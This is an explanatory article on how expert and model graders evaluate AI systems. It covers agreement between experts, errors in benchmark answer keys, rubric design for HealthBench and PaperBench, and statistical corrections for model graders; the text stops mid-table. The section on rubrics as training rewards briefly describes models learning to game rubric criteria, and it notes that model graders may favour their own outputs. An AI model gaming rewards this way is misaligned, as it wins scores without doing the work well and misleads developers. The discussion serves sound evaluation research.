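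The Olympiad had already found judges, written a marking scheme and chosen a date, so Google DeepMind did not need to. About 600 students attempt six problems each, producing some 3,600 solutions, and one AI system's six solutions add less than 0.2% to the grading. If 100 systems entered, the number of solutions would grow by a sixth, and the organizers would need more judges or a limit on entries.

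The disadvantage is that the competition sets the dates. The wait for a yearly event ranges from almost nothing to almost a year, depending on when a system is ready, and averages six months if systems are finished at random times. First Proof could offer shorter waits because it copied the methods of journal refereeing and chose its own dates, but it had to recruit its own referees.

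## How often do experts agree about the same piece of work?

Two experts who independently grade the same piece of work often disagree, about 20 to 30% of the time in the three professional tests below. Test builders therefore collect several verdicts on each piece, so the experts can grade fewer pieces. Experts with time for 120 verdicts a week can grade 120 pieces at one verdict each, but only 40 at three each.

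### Two measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of pieces on which two graders give the same verdict. If graders A and B judge the same 100 reports, their percent agreement is the number of reports on which their verdicts match.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A fails | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 30 reports, or 70%. Some of that is luck. A passes half of the reports and B passes 60%, so if both gave verdicts at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

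κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. If graders agree 70% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly everything passes. If A and B each pass 80 of 100 reports, and agree on 65 passes and five failures, they agree on 70% of the reports. But chance alone would give 68% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.06.

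Experts agree fairly well on narrow questions. In *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), three financial analysts, each with about ten years of experience, judged whether AI-written reports met specific yes-or-no criteria. Pairs of analysts agreed 81% of the time on average, with a mean kappa of 0.62.

### Agreement in GDPval

GDPval requires a broader judgment because each grader has to rank whole deliverables. OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations from nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US gross domestic product, favoring jobs that are done mainly on computers and have the highest total wages.

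Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict 1 if the grader prefers the AI's deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie count as half agreement. By this measure, agreement between experts averaged 70.8%, and agreement between the project's model grader and experts averaged 65.7%.

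Agreement was highest for the weakest AI models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. As AI gets closer to professional quality, each verdict becomes less certain, so a test needs more verdicts. OpenAI also asked other experts to rate deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost to the human. They preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of their ratings.

### What a second and third opinion buy

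The agreement rate gives a rough idea of how reliable one expert is, under two simplifying assumptions. Each comparison has one right verdict out of two, with no ties, and graders make mistakes independently. If each grader is right with probability p, two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

Agreement of 71% gives p ≈ 0.82. A majority of three is right if all three graders are right or exactly two are:

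p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.92.

So tripling the expert time reduces the error rate from about 18% to 8%. The table extends the calculation to larger panels. It uses 109 minutes per verdict, the average time GDPval's experts took to grade a task for the first time.

| Graders | Majority is right | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 1.8 hours |
| 3 | 92% | 5.5 hours |
| 5 | 96% | 9.1 hours |
| 7 | 98% | 12.7 hours |

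Each task takes a professional about seven hours, and a panel of five spends longer than that judging the work.

A test builder can save some of this time by calling the third grader only when the first two disagree. The majority verdict is the same, and the average number of graders per piece falls from 3 to 2.29. But results take longer for the 29% of pieces that have to wait for another expert.

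The calculation fails if experts share a bias. Suppose polished formatting misleads every grader on 10% of the tasks. For overall agreement to be 71%, graders must agree on about 68% of the other tasks, which means each is right on about 80% of those. Over all tasks, one grader is then right 72% of the time and a majority of three only 80%. The agreement rate is still 71%, so it can't be used to detect the bias. The original equation also has a second solution, p ≈ 0.18, because graders who are right 18% of the time agree with each other as often as graders who are right 82% of the time.

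A majority vote also fails when there is no single right answer. Some clients want a short memo and others a thorough one. If 82% of lawyers prefer the short one, the other 18% have not made a mistake, and the vote only identifies the more popular preference. A win rate is more informative because it keeps the minority's votes.

### Why physicians disagree

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) looked for the causes of disagreement in 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. HealthBench is a medical test in which graders decide whether an AI's answer meets a written criterion. A case is one answer paired with one criterion, and 94% of cases had exactly two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of their verdicts were passes, they would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance,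 is only about 0.36.

Differences between physicians account for 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts, and leaving out the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. A few unusually harsh or lenient physicians therefore do not explain the disagreement. Differences between criteria account for another 15.8% of the variance, because some criteria are easier to meet than others.

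Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to noise in the physicians' judgment, but that is probably too high. Their statistical model has no separate term for the quality of each answer, so the remainder also includes differences in quality that every physician would recognize. The split rate allows a rough correction. With two graders per case, disagreement contributes half the split rate, or about 0.11, to a total variance of 0.77 × 0.23 ≈ 0.18, so it still accounts for a little over 60% of the variance.

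Missing information made disagreement more likely. Physicians had separately labeled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty present. Graders split on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% when the only uncertainty was in medicine itself and 13.2% when there was none. One possible reason is that physicians agree a good answer to a medically uncertain question should admit the uncertainty, but imagine different patients when a detail is missing. These categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, though, so most of it has no known cause.

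### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Expert disagreement also affects tests with a fixed answer key, because experts write the key. The research organization FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to compare biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam with the published literature. It judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

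The exam's organizers, Phan and colleagues, responded with lower estimates of expert disagreement with the answers: 15.4% for the whole exam and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. The 18% figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to mark a question as disputed. The organizers also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would update with corrections.

The number of objections required to flag a question matters because reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose three reviewers independently check each question, and each wrongly objects to 5% of the sound ones. If one objection is enough, they will flag 14% of the sound questions. If two must object, they will flag fewer than 1%, but they will also miss more real errors.

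In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions for the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Outside experts reviewed each question, several AI models attempted it eight times, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. They kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. Many revisions corrected only the formatting or the explanation that came with the answer, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers.

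The change in AI scores gives a better idea of how many questions had scoring problems. On questions whose wording or answer the team had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose by 38.04 percentage points. On the whole exam, it rose by 9.95 points. If the rise came only from the changed questions, their share of the exam was

9.95 / 38.04 ≈ 26%.

The figures for most of the other models are similar. This share includes some formatting corrections and leaves out any errors among the unresolved questions. The higher scores also do not prove that the new answers are right, because AI models helped find and repair the faults, which could have moved the answer key toward answers that models tend to give.

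Even if only 15% of the answers in the key are wrong, which is the organizers' lower estimate, a system that knows every right answer will score about 85%.

### Which disagreements can be cured?

More time helps when graders are careless or inconsistent. Some of the errors that audits found in Humanity's Last Exam probably resulted from its five-minute limit on checking solutions. A test builder can measure inconsistency by giving graders the same work again some weeks later. No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so its data cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from inconsistency, though it could be a lot. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked twice at breast biopsies with atypical cells, a borderline finding, and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

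Better instructions help when graders have understood the task differently. First Proof's editors, for example, explained how to tell minor revisions from major ones. For HealthBench, the obvious remedy is to add the missing details about the patient. Adding details would not remove most of the disagreement in GDPval, whose graders considered 89% of the task descriptions well specified. Even if all disagreement on the other 11% came from the descriptions, that would explain at most 11 of the 29 percentage points of disagreement. Unclear grading instructions may explain some of the rest.

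Clearer criteria can also make graders more consistent without making them more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had an AI model rewrite the grading criteria on which five model graders disagreed most. They tested the new wording on news summaries, chat replies and HealthBench cases that people had already rated. Agreement among the model graders clearly rose on the summaries, but their ratings came no closer to the human ones on any of the three datasets. Human experts might respond differently, but the experiment shows why a rise in agreement is weak evidence of better grading.

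More time or better instructions will not remove a real difference of professional opinion. Two experienced editors can read two versions of an article carefully, understand the assignment the same way, and still disagree about which is better. A test builder could instruct both editors to favor brevity, but the test would then measure the builder's preference instead of theirs. Using more graders will at least show how opinion is divided within the profession.

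### What to expect of a model grader

Because experts disagree with each other, a model grader cannot agree with all of them. Under the assumptions of the majority-vote calculation, even a perfect grader would agree with a single GDPval expert only 82% of the time. The accuracy q of GDPval's model grader follows from its 65.7% agreement with experts:

q × 0.822 + (1 − q) × 0.178 = 0.657,

which gives q ≈ 0.74. The five-point gap in agreement is therefore an eight-point gap in accuracy, 74% against 82%. A majority of three experts increases the gap to 18 points. Running the same model three times would probably help less than adding two experts, because the model is likely to repeat its mistakes. The model grader was also based on GPT-5, and it agreed less with experts about the work of strong OpenAI models, perhaps because models tend to favor their own output.

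On narrow criteria, model graders can do better than human experts. The three models that Luan and colleagues tested agreed with the financial analysts 85% of the time on average, more often than the analysts agreed with each other. By the same arithmetic, if errors are independent, the models are about 94% accurate and the analysts 89%.

Agreement among model graders is much weaker evidence. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared five model graders with three human raters on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On two subjective criteria, the models' scores correlated with each other about as strongly as the human raters' scores did. But the models' scores correlated with the humans' only 58% as strongly as the humans' did with each other on one criterion, and 66% as strongly on the other. On a criterion with checkable requirements,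 the figure was 88%.

The choice of reference can also make a model grader look better than it is. On the checkable criterion, the correlation between a model and one person was 0.418, below the 0.474 between two people. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared the models with the average of all three raters, the correlation rose to 0.519, and the models seemed to outperform people. The average is easier to match because the raters' individual errors partly cancel. For a fair comparison, they set one rater aside and compared both that person and the model with the average of the other two. Checking a model grader this way requires at least three expert labels on every piece of work in the sample.

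## How do rubrics let a model apply an expert's judgment?

Model graders do better on narrow questions than on broad ones, and a rubric breaks a broad judgment into narrow questions. For example, a model has to guess what a physician would care about when it grades whether a medical answer is good, but it can tell whether the answer says when a patient should check her blood sugar just by reading it. The expert uses their judgment to choose the questions and decide how much each one counts.

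Experts write the criteria once for each task. Each time an AI system attempts the task, a model grader compares the answer with every criterion, and a program adds up the points. The experts' workload depends on the number of tasks instead of the number of answers, so 500 tasks need 500 rubrics for testing two models or two hundred. Experts can also finish the rubrics before a new model exists, so the grader can mark the model's answers on the day it comes out.

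Rubrics differ in how finely they divide the judgment. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), describes three kinds. A grader gives one overall score with a holistic rubric, a score on each of several qualities with an analytic rubric, and a yes-or-no verdict on each requirement with an atomic rubric. HealthBench and PaperBench, two tests that OpenAI published in 2025, use atomic rubrics.

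### HealthBench: points for a medical answer

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians from 60 countries. The test has 5,000 health conversations, each with its own physician-written criteria, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a version anyone can run. AI generated some of the conversations, and others came from people trying to make models fail. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation.

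Each criterion has a point value, which is positive for something a good answer should contain and negative for a fault. The score is

points for all criteria met / total of the positive points.

Suppose a woman with type 2 diabetes writes that her doctor wants her to start insulin, and she is afraid of needles and of low blood sugar. An answer invented for this example explains why she needs insulin, tells her how to monitor her blood sugar, and advises her to settle the dose with her doctor. It doesn't address her fear of needles, and it mentions a blood test result she never gave. The table shows its score under a sample rubric from Inspect Evals.

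| Criterion | Points | Met? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why insulin is needed | 5 | yes | 5 |
| Gives safety monitoring instructions | 7 | yes | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 | no | 0 |
| Recommends consulting a professional about the dose | 4 | yes | 4 |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 | yes | −8 |
| Gives an overly technical explanation | −2 | no | 0 |

The answer earns 8 of 22 possible points, or 36%. Without the invented test result, it would have earned 16, or 73%. A very bad answer can score below zero.

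If a physician needs half an hour to write and review one rubric, which is only a guess, all 5,000 rubrics take 2,500 hours.

OpenAI checked its model grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians who had judged the same answers by the same criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas report that the grader's macro F1 was 0.709. The F1 score for the verdict "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that were right with the share of truly met criteria that it found. Macro F1 averages that score with the equivalent one for "not met". This is more demanding than counting matches. Physicians judged the criterion met in 77% of cases, so a grader that always gave the verdict "met" would match them 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44. By OpenAI's measure of agreement, the model agreed with physicians 55 to 75% of the time, depending on the topic, and physicians agreed with each other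 over the same range.

### PaperBench: a tree of requirements

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning research. For each of 20 papers from a 2024 conference, an agent has to write code from scratch that reproduces the paper's results.

The rubric for a paper is a tree. At the top is the whole replication, which branches into the paper's main contributions and then into smaller requirements, until an expert who knows the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 of these final requirements, or 416 per paper on average, though one paper has 69 and another 1,963. Each requirement passes or fails, and the score of a branch is the weighted average of the scores below it. Suppose a rubric gives the methods a weight of 3 and the results a weight of 1. An attempt that meets two of three equally weighted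 method requirements, and none of the result requirements, scores

(3 × 2/3 + 1 × 0) / (3 + 1) = 50%.

Two research engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's original authors corrected it. This took "many tens of hours" per paper over several weeks.

The model grader, OpenAI's o3-mini, checks each requirement separately, using the paper and the most relevant files. Grading one attempt costs about $66. Starace and colleagues estimate that an expert would need 12 hours, which would cost $1,200 at $100 an hour.

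Starace and colleagues tested the grader on attempts at five papers that people had already marked by hand. Its F1 score was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. It did best at judging whether results matched the paper (0.94) and worst at judging whether code correctly implemented a method (0.72), which takes more understanding. They treated the human verdicts as correct, so the test does not show how often two experts would have agreed.

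### When a rubric pays for itself

Let W be the expert hours needed to write a rubric, g the hours an expert needs to grade one answer directly, and c the expert hours per answer that go into checking the model grader. For n answers, a rubric saves expert time if

n × g > W + n × c, or n > W / (g − c).

For a PaperBench paper, g is about 12 and W could be 60. Without any checks, the rubric breaks even at five attempts.

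| Attempts marked | Hours if experts grade directly | Hours to write the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 60 |
| 5 | 60 | 60 |
| 18 | 216 | 60 |
| 100 | 1,200 | 60 |

If an expert also regrades one attempt in ten, which takes an average of 1.2 hours per attempt, a paper's rubric needs six attempts to break even on expert time. In their main experiment, Starace and colleagues ran six models three times on each of 20 papers, which made 18 attempts per paper and 360 in total. Experts would have needed 4,320 hours to grade all of them, while writing the rubrics took about 1,200 hours. Using the model grader on 360 attempts would cost about $24,000.

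The result depends heavily on g. If an expert could reach a sound overall verdict on a replication in four hours without going through 416 requirements, the break-even point would be 15 attempts.

The costs can be very different when answers are short, as a Chinese legal test shows. In *LEXRUBRIC*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had three legal experts work on each task, at $44 to $74 per expert. The total was about $154,000, or $237 for each of the 649 tasks that passed quality control. Once the rubrics were finished, experts scored answers from six models for about $1.50 per expert per task, or 25 cents an answer. At that rate, a rubric would have to be used on about 950 answers to recover its cost.

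But 25 cents is an unusually low price for checking a legal answer against about 19 criteria. It also excludes the work of determining the right answer, which the experts had already done when they wrote the rubric. If grading an answer from scratch cost $10, the rubric would break even at 24 answers. The test's first comparison covered 18 models, which would nearly have recovered the cost of writing the rubric.

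Rubrics therefore suit benchmarks, in which many systems attempt the same task. They save little time on ordinary work, where a client needs one contract reviewed or a laboratory wants one research paper checked. An expert would usually take longer to write a detailed rubric for a single memo than to just read the memo. Criteria general enough to apply to many tasks can help. HealthBench uses 34 of these, on behaviors such as recognizing an emergency, across 3,671 conversations. However, a general criterion cannot cover the facts that make a particular memo right or wrong.

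### Do model graders apply the criteria as experts do?

On narrow criteria, models can often apply an expert's judgment about as consistently as a second expert would. In the financial test by Luan and colleagues, models agreed with analysts slightly more often than the analysts agreed with each other. The analysts were also more likely to disagree on items where the models disagreed. All three models gave the same verdict on 3,436 of 4,052 items, and the three analysts were unanimous on 83% of those. When both groups were unanimous, they reached the same verdict 98.7% of the time. When the models split, the analysts split on 60% of the items. A test builder could therefore send experts only the 15% of items on which the models disagree, though this would miss any mistakes that all three models share.

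The legal test had a similar result. Its grader, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with each of three experts on 79% of criteria on average, with a kappa of 0.59. Chen, Li and colleagues do not report how often the experts agreed with each other, so the result does not show that the model was as good as a second expert. The kappa is close to the 0.62 among the financial analysts, but they graded different work.

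Rankings are more stable than scores. When Chen, Li and colleagues replaced the grader with Kimi K2.6, the top system's score fell from 75% to 68% for the same answers, but the two graders ordered over 98% of the pairs of systems the same way. The grader and the experts agreed on the order of 90% of pairs, but that figure comes from only six systems and 50 tasks. The ranking of all 18 systems is also easier to reproduce because four of them scored below 20%. Such a grader is more reliable for a company comparing models than for a regulator checking whether a model scores above 70%.

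Clearer wording does not necessarily make model graders agree more with experts. In Han and Kim's rewriting experiment, clearer criteria made model graders agree more with each other on news summaries, but not with people. Rewriting an equal number of other criteria, as a control, had little effect even on the graders' agreement with each other. On HealthBench, rewriting the contested criteria did not raise agreement among the graders, and their macro F1 against physicians fell by 0.023, a drop small enough to be due to chance. A likely explanation is that an ambiguous criterion has two reasonable readings. The rewrite keeps one, and all the graders apply it, but the physicians may have meant the other, and someone would have to ask them to find out.

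### Where criteria go wrong

Experts write a rubric before they see the answers, so they may miss something that makes an unexpected answer good. One PaperBench requirement is that the code sort a reward signal into 32 bins. That is fair when the task is to copy a published method, but in a test of original research, a similar requirement would penalize a system that found a better one. Olympiad judges can extend their rubric to cover an unexpected answer, which a model grader cannot do if it only checks a fixed list.

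HealthBench may have a milder form of this problem. Physicians writing without AI scored 13%, while two OpenAI models from April 2025, o3 and GPT-4.1, scored 49% in the same comparison. Some of that gap may be a real difference in quality, but 39% of the criteria concern completeness, and a busy physician probably writes a shorter reply than a chatbot. A patient might prefer the shorter reply, but the score would not reflect that.

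Model graders can also follow the wording of a criterion too closely. One criterion in the legal test gives 7 points for saying that two defendants may be suspected of selling counterfeit goods or of counterfeiting trademarks. One answer said that their conduct fitted those crimes better than the crime under discussion. A lawyer might well have given it the points, but the grader gave it none because it did not say directly that the defendants might be suspected. Chen, Li and colleagues had told the grader to be strict and to reject matches that needed much interpretation.

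Long criteria make this worse. If one criterion contains three requirements, and an answer independently has an 80% chance of meeting each, it meets all three only 51% of the time. If each requirement were a separate criterion, the answer would earn 80% of the points on average. Han and Kim cite earlier research in which complex rubrics lowered agreement between model graders and people, while good examples, added context and a separate check for each criterion tended to raise it. But splitting criteria has limits. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the wording and length of HealthBench's criteria, together with the length of the answers, explained only about 1% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

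Adding up points can hide a fatal mistake. A contract that meets 19 of 20 requirements is useless if the one it misses is naming the right party. In OfficeTown, a test built from simulated organizations, GPT-5.6 Terra earned a higher average share of the points than Claude Opus 5.5 (76% against 68%), but Claude met every required criterion on more tasks (51% against 39%). Wei and colleagues therefore had experts rate the importance of each criterion. Even the best system, GPT-6 Astra, missed at least one critical requirement on 21% of the tasks that had them. Subtracting points for errors, as HealthBench does, is a weaker remedy because an answer can make up for a dangerous error by being thorough elsewhere.

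### Rubrics written by models

Writing the criteria takes most of the expert time, so having a model write them could save more of it. Starace and colleagues tried this with models such as o1 and found that the models summarized papers well but could not produce a reliable rubric on their own. Models have improved greatly since then, and test builders now often start from a model's draft.

Luan and colleagues used models instead of experts to write the criteria. The models read ten reports on each of 104 financial questions and drafted 14,450 criteria. A criterion was kept only if three model graders agreed on whether each of the ten reports met it, and if at least one report met it and at least one did not. Only 2,600 criteria, or 18%, passed both filters. Every report met 1,056 of the 1,087 criteria that the second filter removed, so the models tended to write criteria that any report would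 meet.

The filters keep criteria that graders apply consistently and that distinguish between the reports. They don't test whether a criterion matters to an investor, and the human analysts applied only a sample of the criteria. The second filter also removed 31 criteria that no report met. Some of these may have been unreasonable, but others could have described what a better system should do.

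Experts can instead review rubrics drafted by a model, as they did for OfficeTown and ByteDance's *Xpertbench*. ByteDance also had senior experts spot-check about 30% of its tasks. Reviewing a draft is probably faster than writing one from scratch, but if the draft looks plausible, the reviewer may not notice what is missing. One safeguard is to have the expert write down the three or four most important requirements before seeing the draft.

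Chen, Li and colleagues also tested their rubrics on answers from three models of different sizes from the same family. If a smaller model outscored a larger one, or if all three scored about the same, they looked for a fault in the rubric. Legal experts approved any repair, and the team dropped tasks that still failed to separate the models. This is an easy way to find bad criteria, though it could also discard sound tasks on which the smaller model really was better.

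Checking the grader requires new expert labels. For *Xpertbench*, experts marked one model's answer to a task and explained each verdict, and the grader used this as an example when it marked other systems' answers. The grader agreed with experts 52 percentage points more often than it disagreed, which means it agreed 76% of the time if there were no ties. The method took so much expert labor that ByteDance applied it to only 245 of its 1,346 tasks. Regular spot checks on a random sample of answers take less expert labor, and statistical methods can use the resulting labels to correct the grader's average score.

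### Rubrics as training rewards

AI developers also use rubrics to train models, replacing an automatic verifier's score with the model grader's. This extends reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring answers, to work that no program can check, such as medical advice and long reports.

Training needs many more rubrics than testing does. If a developer wants rubrics for 20,000 requests and each takes an expert one hour, the work takes 20,000 hours, or about a year for ten people working full time. A model may use each rubric to mark hundreds of answers, so the rubrics require little expert time per answer, but the total is high enough to make model-written criteria attractive.

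Flaws in the criteria also matter more in training, because the model gets rewarded for anything the grader accepts. If a rubric gives four points for recommending a doctor, the model may learn to end every answer that way, even when the patient has just seen one. Chen, Han and colleagues describe how developers counter this by training a special grader on human labels, adding negative criteria to penalize new tricks, or combining the rubric with a program that tests whether the work functions. The last option is the most robust, but it is only available for work that a program can partly check. Adding negative criteria works only after a person or another model has noticed the trick.

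A rubric is also less useful as a test once developers have used it for training, because a high score may show only that the model has learned the rubric's criteria. Test builders therefore need experts to write separate criteria. PaperBench hides its rubrics from the agents during their attempts for a similar reason.

### New tasks and better answers

Someone still has to decide what good work looks like when AI systems take on a new kind of task. Starace and colleagues contacted 42 authors to find 20 who would help with the rubrics, and found it hard to train other people to write them well. A paper's author knows which details affect the result. A model that reads the paper may not find that information there, so the authors' clarifications became part of the task.

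Starace and colleagues expect that more reliable graders will need less detailed rubrics, which would take less work to write. An expert might then write 40 requirements for a paper instead of 416, and leave the grader to work out what each one involves. The expert would be relying more on the grader's understanding of the field, and checking that understanding takes expert labels.

Experts also have to revise old rubrics. As models improve, most answers meet the original criteria, and the remaining differences are in things nobody thought to list. Experts need to read some of the best answers, add criteria for what distinguishes them, and remove criteria that penalize good work. The model grader can then regrade all the earlier answers without more expert time, so that scores stay comparable. If a PaperBench rubric needed 15 hours of revision for each generation of models, and each generation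 brought 18 new attempts, experts would spend about 50 minutes per attempt instead of 12 hours.

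## How far can statistics stretch a small number of expert grades?

A model grader can score every answer an AI system gives, while experts may have time to grade only a few. Statistical methods can combine the two sets of grades into a result that is as trustworthy as an average of expert grades alone but requires fewer expert grades. With a good model grader and thousands of answers, this can reduce the number of expert grades needed by about half, but the reduction is very small on a test with a few dozen tasks.

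### What each set of grades shows alone

Suppose a system has answered 10,000 legal questions, and experts grade a random 100 of the answers as pass or fail. If L is the number of expert labels and σ is the standard deviation of a single label, the average of the labels has a standard error of

σ / √L.

For pass-or-fail labels, the standard deviation σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the true pass rate. If p is 60%, the standard error with 100 labels is 4.9 percentage points, so the experts' average will be within about 9.6 points of the truth 95% of the time. Halving that margin takes four times as many labels.

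Now suppose a model grader scores all 10,000 answers. It passes 95% of the good ones, but also 30% of the bad ones. In total it passes

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 69%.

The margin of error is now less than one point, but the result is nine points too high. Grading more answers would narrow the margin without bringing the result any closer to 60%.

The size of the error also depends on the system. If a second system's true pass rate is 80%, the same grader will report 82%, so a real gap of 20 points looks like 13. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that the order of the systems can reverse when a grader uses its own answers as the key. Suppose the grader's answers are right on 80 of 100 true-or-false questions. A system that gets those 80 and ten more right, and makes the same mistakes as the grader on the last ten, scores 90%, while a perfect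 system scores 80% because it is marked wrong on all 20 questions the grader got wrong.

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) took machine translations that people had already scored and compared pairs of translation systems using only the grades of GEMBA, a language-model grader. The resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between systems only about 30% of the time.

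High agreement with experts is not enough to prevent this. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons with no real difference. In one case, the model grader's kappa with human graders was 0.81, usually considered excellent, but the raw model grades produced a "significant" difference about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

### Correcting the model with a few expert labels

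Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, uses the expert labels to measure the model grader's average error and then removes it. Let U be the number of answers that only the model has graded. The simplest version is

estimate = average model grade on the U answers + average of (expert label − model grade) on the L answers.

In the legal example, suppose experts pass 57 of the 100 answers they grade and the model passes 66 of the same 100. The model's pass rate is nine points too high on this sample. The model passes 69% of the other 9,900 answers, so the estimated pass rate is 69 − 9 = 60%.

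The more general version has a weight, λ, that controls how much the model grades count:

estimate = E + λ × (M_U − M_L).

E is the experts' average, and M_U and M_L are the model's averages on the U and L answers. If λ is 1, the formula is the same as the simple version, and if λ is 0, the model has no influence. In the example, M_U is three points above M_L, which suggests that the experts got a slightly weaker sample than usual, so the formula raises their 57% average.

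The estimate is unbiased because M_U and M_L are averages of the same grader's scores on two random samples from the same pool. Over many repetitions, their difference averages zero, however bad the grader is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for pass-or-fail grades when the weight is chosen without using the labels. The experts' sample must be random. If experts pick the answers they find easiest to grade, M_U and M_L can differ systematically, and the correction will be wrong. The method also treats the expert labels as the truth, so it keeps any bias the experts share.

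The best weight depends on how closely the model's grades follow the experts'. Let m be the standard deviation of a model grade and ρ the correlation between model grades and expert labels. The variance of the estimate is

σ²/L + λ²m²(1/L + 1/U) − 2λρσm/L.

This is smallest when λ = ρσ / (m(1 + L/U)), and with that weight the variance becomes

(σ²/L) × (1 − ρ² × U/(L + U)).

When U is much larger than L, the fraction U/(L + U) is close to 1, and the variance is about 1 − ρ² times what the experts' labels would give alone. The share of labels saved is therefore about ρ². If the correlation is 0.6, ρ² is 0.36, and 64 labels give about the same precision as 100 would alone. Experts who grade 25 answers a week would finish in under three weeks instead of four, though each answer would still take as long to grade.

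*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) recommends this as a rule of thumb for planning a study. It shows that for pass-or-fail grades, no unbiased method can do better with the same labels and model grades once the sample is large. The legal grader's grades have a correlation of 0.69 with the experts' grades, so using it reduces the number of expert labels needed by about 47%. With 100 labels and the best weight, the margin of error falls from 9.6 points to 7.0.

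By the same arithmetic, GDPval's model grader would save only about 10% of the expert labels. It agreed with experts 65.7% of the time. If wins and losses are equally common and there are no ties, the correlation between two graders is twice their agreement rate minus 1, which here is 0.31. Because the experts disagree with each other, even a grader that was always right would correlate with a single expert at only 0.64 and would save about 41% of the labels.

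### Tests with few tasks

The fraction U/(L + U) makes the saving much smaller on many of the hardest tests. The table shows how many expert labels, combined with model grades on the remaining tasks, match the precision of 100 expert labels alone. It assumes a correlation of 0.6 and one answer per task.

| Tasks in the test | Expert labels needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100 |
| 150 | 84 |
| 200 | 78 |
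| 500 | 69 |
| 10,000 | 64 |

With only 100 tasks, experts have to grade all of them to get the precision of 100 labels, because there are no further answers for a model to grade. A builder who accepts less precision can use fewer expert grades. If experts graded half of GDPval's 220 tasks and a model grader with a correlation of 0.6 covered the rest, the result would be as precise as 134 expert labels.

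Running the system several times on each task averages out random variation in its performance on those tasks, but gives no information about how it would do on others.

Writing more tasks would solve the problem, but writing a task usually takes longer than grading an answer. Suppose a task takes ten hours to write and an answer takes one hour to grade. Going from 100 tasks to 200 takes 1,000 hours of writing and saves 22 hours of grading per system, so the time saved would exceed the time spent writing only after 46 systems. Prediction-powered inference is more useful where nobody has to write the tasks, such as when experts check a sample of the requests that a deployed system has already answered.

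A builder with few tasks can compare two systems more precisely by giving both the same tasks. Experts grade both answers to each task, and the builder averages the differences, so the difficulty of the task mostly cancels out. Gao and colleagues calculated that, across their six sets of translations, giving each system different inputs would raise the variance of a human-only comparison by 16% to 181% on average. The builder can also add model grades to the paired comparison. The saving in expert grades is then the squared correlation between the experts' score differences and the model's, which can be low even if the model grades each system well separately.

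### Choosing which answers to send to experts

So far L has been fixed, but a builder with a budget can choose how many answers to send to experts. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) worked out the best share to send in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*. In their design, the model grades every answer, and each answer also goes to an expert with probability π. When an expert grades an answer, the difference between the expert's grade and the model's is weighted by 1/π to account for similar answers that no expert saw.

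Let c_e be the cost of an expert label, c_m the cost of a model grade, V the variance of the expert labels and D the average squared difference between the model's grade and the expert's. If every answer has the same chance of going to an expert, the best rate is

π = √( (c_m / c_e) × D / (V − D) ).

Experts should grade a larger share of the answers when the grading model is less accurate or more expensive to run. If D is close to V or exceeds it, the model's grades are not worth collecting, and experts should grade everything.

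If an expert label costs $100, a model grade costs $0.50, and D is 40% of V, the best rate is √(0.005 × 0.4/0.6), or about 6%. The table compares this plan with one that gives the same precision by paying for 100 expert labels and no model grades.

| | Experts only | Experts and model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers needed | 100 | 753 |
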